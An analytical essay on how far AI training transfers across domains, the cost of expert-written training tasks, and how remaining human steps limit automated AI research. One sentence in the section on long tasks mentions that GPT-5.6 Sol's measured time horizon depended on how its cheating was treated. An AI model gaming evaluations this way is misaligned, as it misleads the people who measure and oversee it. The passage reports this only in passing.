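Graders are most reliable in mathematics and programming, so strong transfer from those subjects would save the most human work. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before RL on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others.

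These averages are fragile, because even two versions of the same model had very different results. The Absolute Zero models set their own coding problems. The version with 7 billion weights gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion version gained about 25 in coding and 24 elsewhere. The 18 models also differed in both training method and subject, so the researchers trained three copies of one small model with identical settings. One copy trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 coding problems, and the third on 40,000 problems from a mixture of other subjects that require knowledge.

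The model trained on mathematics also improved at coding. It and the model trained on code both got worse at questions about law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning, since proofs and programs both proceed by exact steps, while a legal question may depend on conflicting evidence in a long document. The third model's results partly support this explanation. It improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-based questions, apparently because those questions have little in common with one another.

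Transfer may also depend on what a model saw in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, coding and science all benefited from RL on other subjects. Logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables, which are rarer in pretraining text, improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. One explanation is that RL partly brings out skills the model already learned from text, in which case almost any practice might help. Even in mathematics and coding, training on other subjects helped much less on the harder tests. If Reed is right that the web contains few step-by-step records of most jobs, transfer will be weakest for the work that most needs new tasks.

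A different approach is to train a model to learn from its own recent experience, the general skill some developers hope practice will teach. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on sequences of tasks in which lessons from one task could help with the next. After training, the model scored higher on tasks later in a sequence. It also improved in two kinds of environment it had not trained in, although the researchers call these results preliminary and claim only "a certain degree" of cross-domain transfer.

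### What 1,800 expert tasks taught GLM 4.7

The most favourable evidence from professional work comes from Mercor, which sells the tasks involved. Mercor (2026) reported in January that a partner, Applied Compute, had trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 874 expert-written tasks. The two companies then expanded the set to almost 2,000 tasks and trained GLM 4.7 on it, the run that Foody described to Sequoia Capital's audience. The tasks were set in Mercor's simulated companies and covered corporate law, management consulting and investment banking.

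The test, APEX-Agents, has the same format as the training tasks but uses different companies and questions, so the rise in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6% is in-domain transfer. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* that before training, GLM 4.7 ran code in 19% of its attempts and often kept repeating a failing command. Afterwards it ran code in 98% of attempts and needed 43 steps on average instead of 72. It also used four times as many tokens, partly because it found and read the large files it needed.

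The comparison is weakened by a difference disclosed in a footnote. The original model ran in a different harness, the software that passes a model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. The team thinks the original's harness often gives higher scores, which would make the true gain larger. But a harness can change scores a lot in either direction. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that, in a later project, repairing faults in a harness raised another model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. One pass through all the training tasks would have added about as much. The test itself also needed repair, and in September Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues released a version that no longer rewards noncommittal answers (*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026).

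For transfer beyond the training format, Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, gives results on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | professional questions with the files supplied and no tools | 52.5% | 58.2% |
| Toolathlon | long jobs across 32 applications | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| GDPval | work from 44 occupations | 55.0% | 62.7% |

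The GDPval result comes from a single run. Scores on two difficult exams, one of them in graduate-level science, hardly changed.

On APEX, the trained model's scores rose strongly in medicine, although none of the training tasks were medical, and fell slightly in finance, although the training included banking. If the gains had come from better knowledge of the professions, finance would have improved more than medicine. Robinson looked at individual answers and found that the trained model left out fewer details. For example, when asked for a diagnostic plan, the original model recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies, while the trained model included them.

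Habits such as checking intermediate results and keeping track of details are useful in nearly any job, and a model may need to learn them only once. Training on the first 2,000 tasks might then carry over to many other jobs, and training on the next 2,000 much less. Mercor could test this by adding training tasks from new professions and measuring how much the model improves in professions still left out of training.

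The September project is the better evidence, because Mercor released the training program and the trained models for others to check. The project trained Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on 1,928 tasks and raised its score on APEX-Agents from 16.1% to 27.3%. Most of the gain remained when the model was run in OpenCode, a harness with very different tools, so tasks can be useful beyond the software they were built for. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. A smaller model's gains carried over even better, probably because it had learned to do more of its work by writing code.

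These results are better than those of Gandhi and colleagues, whose generated terminal tasks did little to raise scores on a human-written benchmark. The experts' tasks may explain the difference, but the models could equally explain it, since GLM 4.7 has 355 billion weights and the largest model in the terminal experiments had 8 billion. Nobody seems to have trained the same large model separately on expert-written and generated tasks and compared how far the training carried over.

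Even within a domain, training carries over only partly to new tasks. After training on hundreds of legal tasks, GLM 4.7 still failed 73% of its attempts at new ones.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can cope with something it has never practised. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The model isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to press a few keys or click on cells to see what happens. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how an in-house studio tried to keep the games unfamiliar. Designers avoided ideas from existing video games. They also treated two of their games as too similar if one program could solve both with half the code that two separate programs would need. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it without help. Thinking of new games was often harder than programming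 them, so measuring transfer to unfamiliar work also takes human effort.

The score rewards learning quickly. On each level it is

level score = (actions a person needed ÷ actions the model needed)²

with a cap for models that beat the human figure. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 earns 1%.

In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score is comparable with the earlier one because it comes from a standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra reached 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. Some news reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the standard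 harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Memory limits probably lowered the earlier scores too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features greatly improved Sol's results in July, so better note-taking may explain some of the gap between March and September. Still, Astra did learn the games. In the harness with OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

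The main uncertainty is what Astra practised beforehand. In March the foundation publicly released 25 of the games, and a developer could have used a model to write thousands of similar ones for training. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of its test. Those versions used coloured grids, which the puzzle files store as numbers. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that green was 3, the correct code, although the prompt never mentioned the codes or the name of the test.

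The result would still be informative if a model had trained on similar games, because the 55 games behind the published scores are deliberately different from the public ones and share few of their mechanics, so a model can't simply memorise solutions. Narrow preparation has also failed to carry over to every game. When researchers wrote a harness around strategies for three of the public games, Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game but stayed at 0.0% on a third. Training on thousands of varied games might carry over better, but it would have to teach the model something general about exploring a new game.

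If Astra did not practise on similar games, its score is strong evidence that training on other work, perhaps code and mathematics, carries over to unfamiliar environments. It would also count against the ARC Prize Foundation's view in March that models' reasoning remained tied to subjects they knew. If Astra did practise on similar games, the score shows transfer within one family of games, and generated tasks may have been enough to produce that transfer. OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by training a version without those games. Either way, a model learned to play dozens of games that nobody had written for its training. ARC Prize calls the format tightly bounded, with fixed rules and clear goals that much real work lacks, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

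### The cost of covering every job without transfer

The studies leave the amount of transfer very uncertain, so it is useful to calculate the cost if there were none. The O*NET database lists 18,797 occupational tasks. Suppose that a model needs 500 practice tasks for each entry, at $2,000 apiece, and that suppliers deliver 50,000 a month, the largest order Foody has mentioned:

18,797 × 500 = 9.4 million practice tasks

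9.4 million × $2,000 = $18.8 billion

9.4 million ÷ 50,000 a month = 188 months, or 15.7 years

The 500 is a guess. Leaving out the 924 entries that public benchmarks cover on Mercor's map would save only about nine months. Other assumptions matter much more:

| Assumption changed | Practice tasks | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 million | $19 billion | 15.7 years |
| Price of $200 | 9.4 million | $1.9 billion | 15.7 years |
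| Price of $10,000 | 9.4 million | $94 billion | 15.7 years |
| 100 practice tasks per entry | 1.9 million | $3.8 billion | 3.1 years |
| 1,000 practice tasks per entry | 18.8 million | $38 billion | 31 years |
| Monthly output doubles every year | 9.4 million | $19 billion | about 4 years |
| 500,000 tasks a month | 9.4 million | $19 billion | 1.6 years |

At $2,000 per task, the speed at which suppliers can deliver tasks is a tighter limit than money. All the tasks together would cost about what OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. But suppliers delivering 50,000 tasks a month would be paid only $1.2 billion a year, so a developer that already had all the money would still wait until the 2040s for the last tasks. Money becomes the tighter limit only if tasks are expensive and the developer wants them quickly. At $10,000 each, getting them all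 within two years would cost $47 billion a year.

Finishing in two years, whatever the price, would require about 390,000 new tasks a month, nearly eight times Foody's figure. At ten hours per task, that is 94 million hours of work, or about 23,500 people working full-time for two years. This is roughly five times the workforce Mercor reported for the second quarter of 2026, but a small fraction of the professionals in the United States. Finding these people would probably be easier than checking nearly 400,000 new tasks and graders every month, since suppliers already describe quality control as their main difficulty.

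Developers would also start with the most valuable tasks on the list. Mercor finds that existing benchmarks concentrate on occupations with the largest total wages. They cover many of the tasks that lawyers do on a computer but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, although its incomplete list of 29 benchmarks makes the gap look larger than it is. A developer that followed the same order could reach much of the most valuable office work years before the 16 are up.

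If training on one task carries over to similar tasks, fewer entries in O*NET would need their own practice tasks. Many entries are closely related, such as preparing financial reports in different industries. If the 18,797 entries fell into 2,000 groups, and 500 practice tasks taught a model everything in a group, people would have to write one million tasks, which would cost $2 billion and take 20 months. The figure of 2,000 is invented, but counting groups is probably more realistic than counting entries, because training transfers well within an environment and poorly between environments. The estimate could still be too low. Mercor's training runs used roughly 640 tasks for each of three professions, if the tasks were evenly divided, and the models still failed most of the test.

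### Work that the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes physical work, such as repairing roofs and lifting patients, at $2,000 a task, as if a model could practise it in office software. The total therefore covers some tasks that nobody could write this way, and it omits the cost of the robots and simulators that physical work would need. It also leaves out the knowledge specific to one workplace that Patel emphasises.

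Even desk jobs involve working with other people. The 22 tasks O*NET lists for lawyers include supervising legal assistants and presenting evidence in court. A practice task for either would need realistic simulated people. Foody expects "virtual coworkers" to be one of the two largest changes in training tasks.

He also expects tasks to get longer. If a tenth of the 9.4 million tasks took 100 hours each, and someone had to work through every task once, the labour would nearly double, from 94 million hours to 179 million.

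The calculation also assumes that finished tasks stay useful. But tasks become less useful as models master them, and they go out of date as tax rules, medical guidelines and software change. If people had to replace a fifth of the 9.4 million tasks each year, they would need to write about 157,000 a month, three times the rate that the calculation assumed for building the collection.

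## How much a remaining human step slows automated AI research

A developer that only wants to speed up its own research needs models that can write code, run experiments and judge what to try next, not models that can do every job in the economy. Even if models did most of this research, people might still write some of the training tasks, choose the goals or check the results, and their speed could limit the whole process. Two formulas, one from computing and one from economics, help estimate how much a remaining human step would slow the research.

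### When machines have to wait for people

Suppose that teaching a model a new research skill takes ten days. People spend two days writing and checking the tasks, and the other eight go on coding, training and analysis that machines can do. If machines do their part 20 times as fast, the eight days shrink to 0.4. The whole cycle then takes 2.4 days, so it runs about 4.2 times as fast as before. Programmers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

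S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Here S is the overall speed-up, a is the share of the original time that machines take over, and k is how many times faster they do that part. In the example, a is 0.8 and k is 20.

| Share of time automated | Machines 5 times as fast | Machines 20 times as fast | Machines infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |
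| 99% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 100 |

Once machines are fast, a developer gains more by shortening the human step than by speeding up the machines further. In the ten-day example, machines that were 200 times as fast instead of 20 would cut the cycle only from 2.4 days to 2.04, while tools that halved the writers' time would cut the cycle to 1.4 days. If ten teams could divide the writing and finish in a fifth of a day, the cycle would take 0.6 days and the speed-up would be nearly 17. If one set of tasks lasted for four cycles, people would spend an average of half a day per cycle on writing, and the speed-up would be about 11.

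More writers help only if they can divide the work. Ten lawyers can write ten tasks at once, but they can't work through one 100-hour task in ten hours.

People can also write the next set of tasks while machines train on the current one. With enough teams on a staggered schedule, a new set would be ready each time the machines finished, and a cycle would end every 0.4 days. This works only if the writers can start before they see the latest results. Training tasks have to suit the model's current ability, so writers may need to know what the newest model fails at before they start. In that case, the machines would again sit idle while people write.

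### When machines can partly replace people

Amdahl's law assumes that each improvement needs a fixed amount of human work. In practice a developer can change the mix, for example by running more attempts on the tasks it already has. Economists describe such choices with a formula in which the two inputs can replace each other to a constant degree:

Y = (w × H^ρ + (1 − w) × M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

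Y is the research done per month, H is human input and M is machine input, each measured relative to its starting value, so all three begin at 1. The weight w describes how much human input matters at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 0.5 and human work becomes 10% more expensive relative to machine work, a cost-minimising developer will use about 5% less human work per unit of machine work.

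With a human weight of 0.2 and no change in human input, research output grows as follows:

| Machine input | Output if σ = 0.2 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 40 |
| unlimited | 1.5 | 5 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the machine term approaches zero as M grows, so output approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ). For σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 1/0.2, or 5. In this case the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with M in place of k. For σ = 0.2, ρ is −4 and the ceiling is 0.2^(−1/4), or about 1.5. Doubling machine input is enough to bring output close to that ceiling.

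The ceiling rises in proportion to human input. Doubling the number of equally good writers, or giving them tools that double what each produces, would raise it from 5 to 10, or from 1.5 to 3. Once machine input is abundant, research output grows at the same rate as effective human input, which is the number of writers times what each produces. Progress can therefore be rapid despite a human bottleneck, as long as the supply of good tasks keeps growing rapidly.

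Nobody seems to have measured σ for task-writing. The closest attempt estimated σ between researchers and the computing used for experiments, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as inconclusive.

### Human inputs in the feedback loop

Both formulas treat machine input as given, but better research also produces better models, which then do more of the research. Cunningham and eight other economists study this loop. In their basic version, people and AI improve algorithms, better algorithms combine with training compute to produce more capable models, and those models help improve the algorithms further. They ask when this would lead to "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing stop growing.

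Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × r × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 means a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The unknown r is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on that index. Acceleration sustains itself if r exceeds 1/6.5, which means each extra point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

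The estimate of r comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' output was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. The authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point has been rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, r would have been 19% over those points, which is above the threshold, so the 9% average is weak evidence of whether r is below the threshold now.

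People contribute to this loop both as researchers, doing the work that AI can't, and as writers of training material, supplying data. The paper treats data as a separate input to a model's capabilities, so a developer could automate the search for better algorithms and still lack the tasks needed to make a model good at, say, legal work. The paper describes a related possibility, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its "broad" capabilities, the ones that matter to the wider economy, lag for lack of data.

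Suppose human input stays fixed. In the substitution formula with σ = 0.5 and a human weight of 0.2, a 1% increase in machine input at first raises research output by 0.8%. After machine input has grown tenfold, another 1% raises output by only 0.29%, and after it has grown a hundredfold, by 0.04%. The loop would therefore weaken as machine input grew, and any acceleration would be temporary.

Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They give the example of a training process with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up:

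1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the parts. Suppose each part uses 50 units of computing and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 to 55, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. The total can't fall below 50 unless AI also improves the first part. The authors expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with new model designs.

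They are fairly hopeful about data. They write that developers may be able to expand the supply of post-training data and automate some of the work, since AI could help design future environments. Revenue from better models also pays for more data. But they found hardly any estimates of what AI developers spend on data, so they left it out of their calculation. In a note for METR (2026), two of them add that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

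### A 52-fold speed-up on one task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives striking evidence of how fast AI can do research. The company asks each new model to speed up the code for training a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

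The figure of 52 can't serve as k in Amdahl's law because it measures how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude worked. It depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. People set the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so the test leaves out the human step.

METR tried something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a project to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR had six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The models made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. People had needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares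 an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. Easy gains would run out even if no human step remained.

Anthropic's figures for its research as a whole are much lower than 52. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this compares two periods rather than research with and without AI.

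The total alone is not enough to attribute the difference between 52 and 2 to human task-writing. An invented research cycle illustrates why. It originally takes ten days: four for coding, four for experiments that run on the developer's chips, one for reviewing code and results, and one for writing tasks and tests.

| Change | Length of cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 1 |
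| Coding 20 times as fast | 6.2 days | 1.6 |
| The same, and nobody has to write tasks | 5.2 days | 1.9 |
| The same, and nobody has to review | 4.2 days | 2.4 |
| Coding 20 times as fast and experiments twice as fast, with both human steps kept | 4.2 days | 2.4 |

In this example, running experiments twice as fast helps as much as removing both human steps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This makes computing a serious alternative explanation, though it doesn't show how long researchers wait for results.

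Anthropic says that as Claude produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, by which the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall speedup. The company now has Claude check every change first, which can shorten the human step without removing it. When Anthropic ran this check on past code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website.

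METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that the company redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered task-writing. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary posted by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish and quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

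### What people still do inside the laboratories

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. Planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

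By OpenAI's count, over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The count covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automated classifier could determine. The effect on speed depends on how long the interventions took, which OpenAI doesn't report. If a researcher spends ten minutes steering a six-hour task, the human part is 1/36 of the original work, and Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 36 times. If the steering takes an hour, the limit is 6 times.

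Some research steps already need less human help. OpenAI's researchers used to bring broken experiments to other teams' office hours. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company's computing capacity had grown too, so agents may not explain the whole increase.

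OpenAI sorts agents' work into six phases, but the "build" phase covers both code and datasets, so its figures can't show how much of the remaining work is task-writing. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more and more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law implies.

In August, OpenAI required staff to run Astra, its most capable model, only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A developer waiting for one set of tasks can likewise use its chips for other work, although that work may be worth less.

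Anthropic's index instead measures automation on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of that work and was fully autonomous in none.

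Neither the 26% nor the 90% figure can serve as the automated share in Amdahl's law, because the index measures how much of the work AI takes part in, not how much time people save. If 26% of the time had dropped to zero and nothing else had changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast, compared with 10 times as fast if 90% had. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that AI systems were helping to judge AI's own work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

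Experiments with automated researchers show more clearly where people are still involved. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

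The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. People did this work once, at the start, and it supported hundreds of hours of machine research. Reusing human work in this way raises the limit that Amdahl's law places on the overall speedup. However, it took another round of testing to find that the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A high rubric score was therefore only a partial measure of what people cared about.

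If a research question has no such score, agents might still do all the engineering, but people have to judge each result. If the researchers who asked the question reject it, the agents have to try again. Each round therefore takes at least as long as the human judgement, however fast the agents work.

Judgement may also become automatable. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had led a session off course, and had its models suggest a next step for each. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. So models could already help researchers avoid some mistakes, but replacing all of the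 researchers' choices would have made much of their good work worse.

AI could greatly accelerate research before it automates all of it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking this. Under Amdahl's law, automating the work that takes up 80% of research time makes research about four times as fast if machines do that work 20 times as fast as people.

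### Why longer tasks tighten the limit

People can write, solve and check short tasks quickly, but this work takes longer as models take on longer projects. To measure how long a task takes a human, researchers time a skilled person doing it. This timed attempt is called a human baseline, and for a 1,000-hour task it takes about half a year of full-time work.

| Length of task | Working time for one person at 40 hours a week | Cost at $150 an hour | Growth in models' time horizon meanwhile, if it doubles every four months |
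|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | just over a day | $1,500 | 1% |
| 100 hours | 2.5 weeks | $15,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 hours | 25 weeks | $150,000 | 170% |

A leading developer can afford even the last row, where two baselines for each of 30 tasks would cost $9 million. But hiring more people would not make any single baseline finish sooner, and by the time the results arrived, models would be able to complete tasks almost three times as long. Researchers can reduce the delay by starting early on tasks they expect future models to be able to complete.

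METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its suite, so its figures for long tasks are based largely on estimates. If those estimates were double the true values, the time horizon of a model near the top of the range could also be about double its true value, a difference equivalent to four months of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied by much more than this depending on how cheating was treated. Greenblatt's 24-hour threshold for models that build environments on their own is in the same uncertain range.

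Researchers can sometimes estimate how long work takes people by looking at work already finished. In the NanoGPT study, METR asked two of the most active contributors how long their improvements had taken and had Claude Opus 4.6 make its own estimates from the record. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% of speed-up, but METR calls the figure very uncertain. Other estimates will probably never be tested. For example, an Anthropic engineer guessed that 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026 would have taken a person four years, and a company is unlikely to have someone repeat that much work to check.

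To train a model on a task, a developer needs to know that a solution exists and how to recognise one, but not how long a person would take. A blind solve provides this but takes as long as a baseline. Foody expects tasks of 100 to 1,000 hours, and if a person had to work through each one, the wait would soon take up most of the cycle. A model that works 20 times as fast as a person, for example, would finish a 1,000-hour task in 50 hours, and a developer could run 64 attempts in parallel in that time. One person working 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks. Tasks built backwards from a known solution or based on finished projects avoid this wait.

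The best evidence for a choice of research project is how the project turns out, which may take six months to learn when people do the work. If machines could do the same work 20 times as fast, the outcome would be known in just over a week, unless the experiments themselves take longer to run. Faster machines would not, however, shorten the time needed to collect a human baseline.

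## When people do each new task once and machines do the rest

In automated AI research, people increasingly set a problem, write its tests and judge the results, while models do the work in between. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, expects most office work to go the same way, an idea he put in the heading "Humans Will Do Things Once" in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (2025).

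His example is tax. People and businesses pay to prepare tax returns millions of times over, so preparation is a variable cost, which rises with the number of returns. Teaching a model to file taxes is a fixed cost, because the model can reuse the skill any number of times. *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (Foody, 2025) had made the same argument that June. Foody applied it to other jobs in an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*). An investment banker who now analyses a new company's files every couple of weeks would teach a model to do it. A customer support worker would look for the model's mistakes and turn each one into a training environment. Both would then move on to whatever models still got wrong. Foody said he would not be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training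 models within five years.

"Once" here means once for the whole economy, since teaching a model a skill can still take hundreds of practice tasks. Suppose a tax return costs $200 when a person prepares it and $2 in computing when a model does, and teaching the model takes 500 practice tasks at $2,000 each. The teaching costs $1 million and each return then saves $198, so the model pays for itself after about 5,050 returns. If tax rules change and people have to replace a fifth of the practice tasks every year, the savings on about 1,010 more returns a year cover the cost. These figures are invented, but people file millions of returns, far more than would be needed to recover these costs.

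### From 100 people to 20 and back

Foody argues, against sceptics, that there will still be reason to pay people to teach models once models outperform most people. He cites one of Mercor's projects, in which a team of 100 people looked for mistakes that a leading model made while using a software tool, and wrote rubrics to score them. At first everyone could easily find tasks that the model failed, but six months later only 20 people could. Mercor then gave the model more tools and moved to tasks that take a person over ten hours, and all 100 people could contribute again.

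The story is good evidence that changing the work can reveal new weaknesses in a model that most of its teachers could no longer stump, but weak evidence of how often this happens. Foody sells human teaching and chose the example himself, and he doesn't name the model or the subject. He also doesn't say whether the model improved because of the team's rubrics or because its developer had trained it on other material. A comparison with a model that never received the rubrics would have helped settle this. Because Mercor added tools and lengthened the tasks at the same time, nobody can tell which change brought the other 80 people back.

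Foody doesn't report how long the revival lasted, but his forecast implies it could have been short. A month later, he told Cowen he would be shocked if models weren't enormously capable at long tasks with many tools within six to twelve months. By June 2026, METR's usual rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, about the length of the tasks in Mercor's project. METR did not consider that figure robust, and its tests mostly cover software work.

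Longer tasks also reduce how many each teacher can complete. Someone who works 40 hours a week can complete at most four ten-hour tasks, so the team of 100 could complete at most 400 a week. Everyone would have work again, but the developer would receive new tasks more slowly than when each took an hour.

### New tasks in economic models

Economists were studying this sequence before language models could do office work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, describe an economy in which machines take over existing tasks while new ones appear that people do better. Their model places tasks on a line from oldest to newest. If N is the position of the newest task and I is the position of the most advanced task that machines can do, then

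tasks done by people = N − I

Each new task replaces an old one, so the total stays the same. Suppose that machines do 60 of 100 tasks and people do 40. If ten new tasks for people replace ten that machines used to do, machines and people each do 50. If machines then take over ten more, the division returns to 60 and 40. People keep the same share as long as N and I advance at the same speed, although the tasks keep changing. In the simplest version of the model, automation lowers employment and workers' share of income, and may lower wages, while new tasks have the opposite effects.

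Foody is optimistic that N will keep up because most of the job categories American statisticians recognise did not exist before the industrial revolution. But this new work appeared over about two centuries, and recent decades are less encouraging. In a 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement by machines, a weaker contribution from new tasks and slower productivity growth.

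Employers at least expect new tasks. In the survey experiment *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), respondents in the treatment group thought it more likely that machines could take over routine work such as tax filing and payroll. Believing more strongly in automation also made respondents more likely to think that new tasks would matter. These are expectations, and they don't show how long people would keep the new tasks.

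Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, come closer to Foody's scenario, because in their model work itself produces the data that machines learn from. Each time people do a task, they make machines better at it, so labour "trains its own replacement". A task passes to machines when they become the cheaper way to do it:

price of computing ÷ machine's output per unit of computing < wage ÷ worker's output per hour

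For example, a worker who earns $50 an hour and writes one report an hour costs $50 per report. If a model needs $80 of computing per report, the worker keeps the task even though the model can do it. Better data might cut the model's cost to $40, and the model would then take over the task. If software companies later bid up the price of computing until a report cost $80 again, the worker would get the task back.

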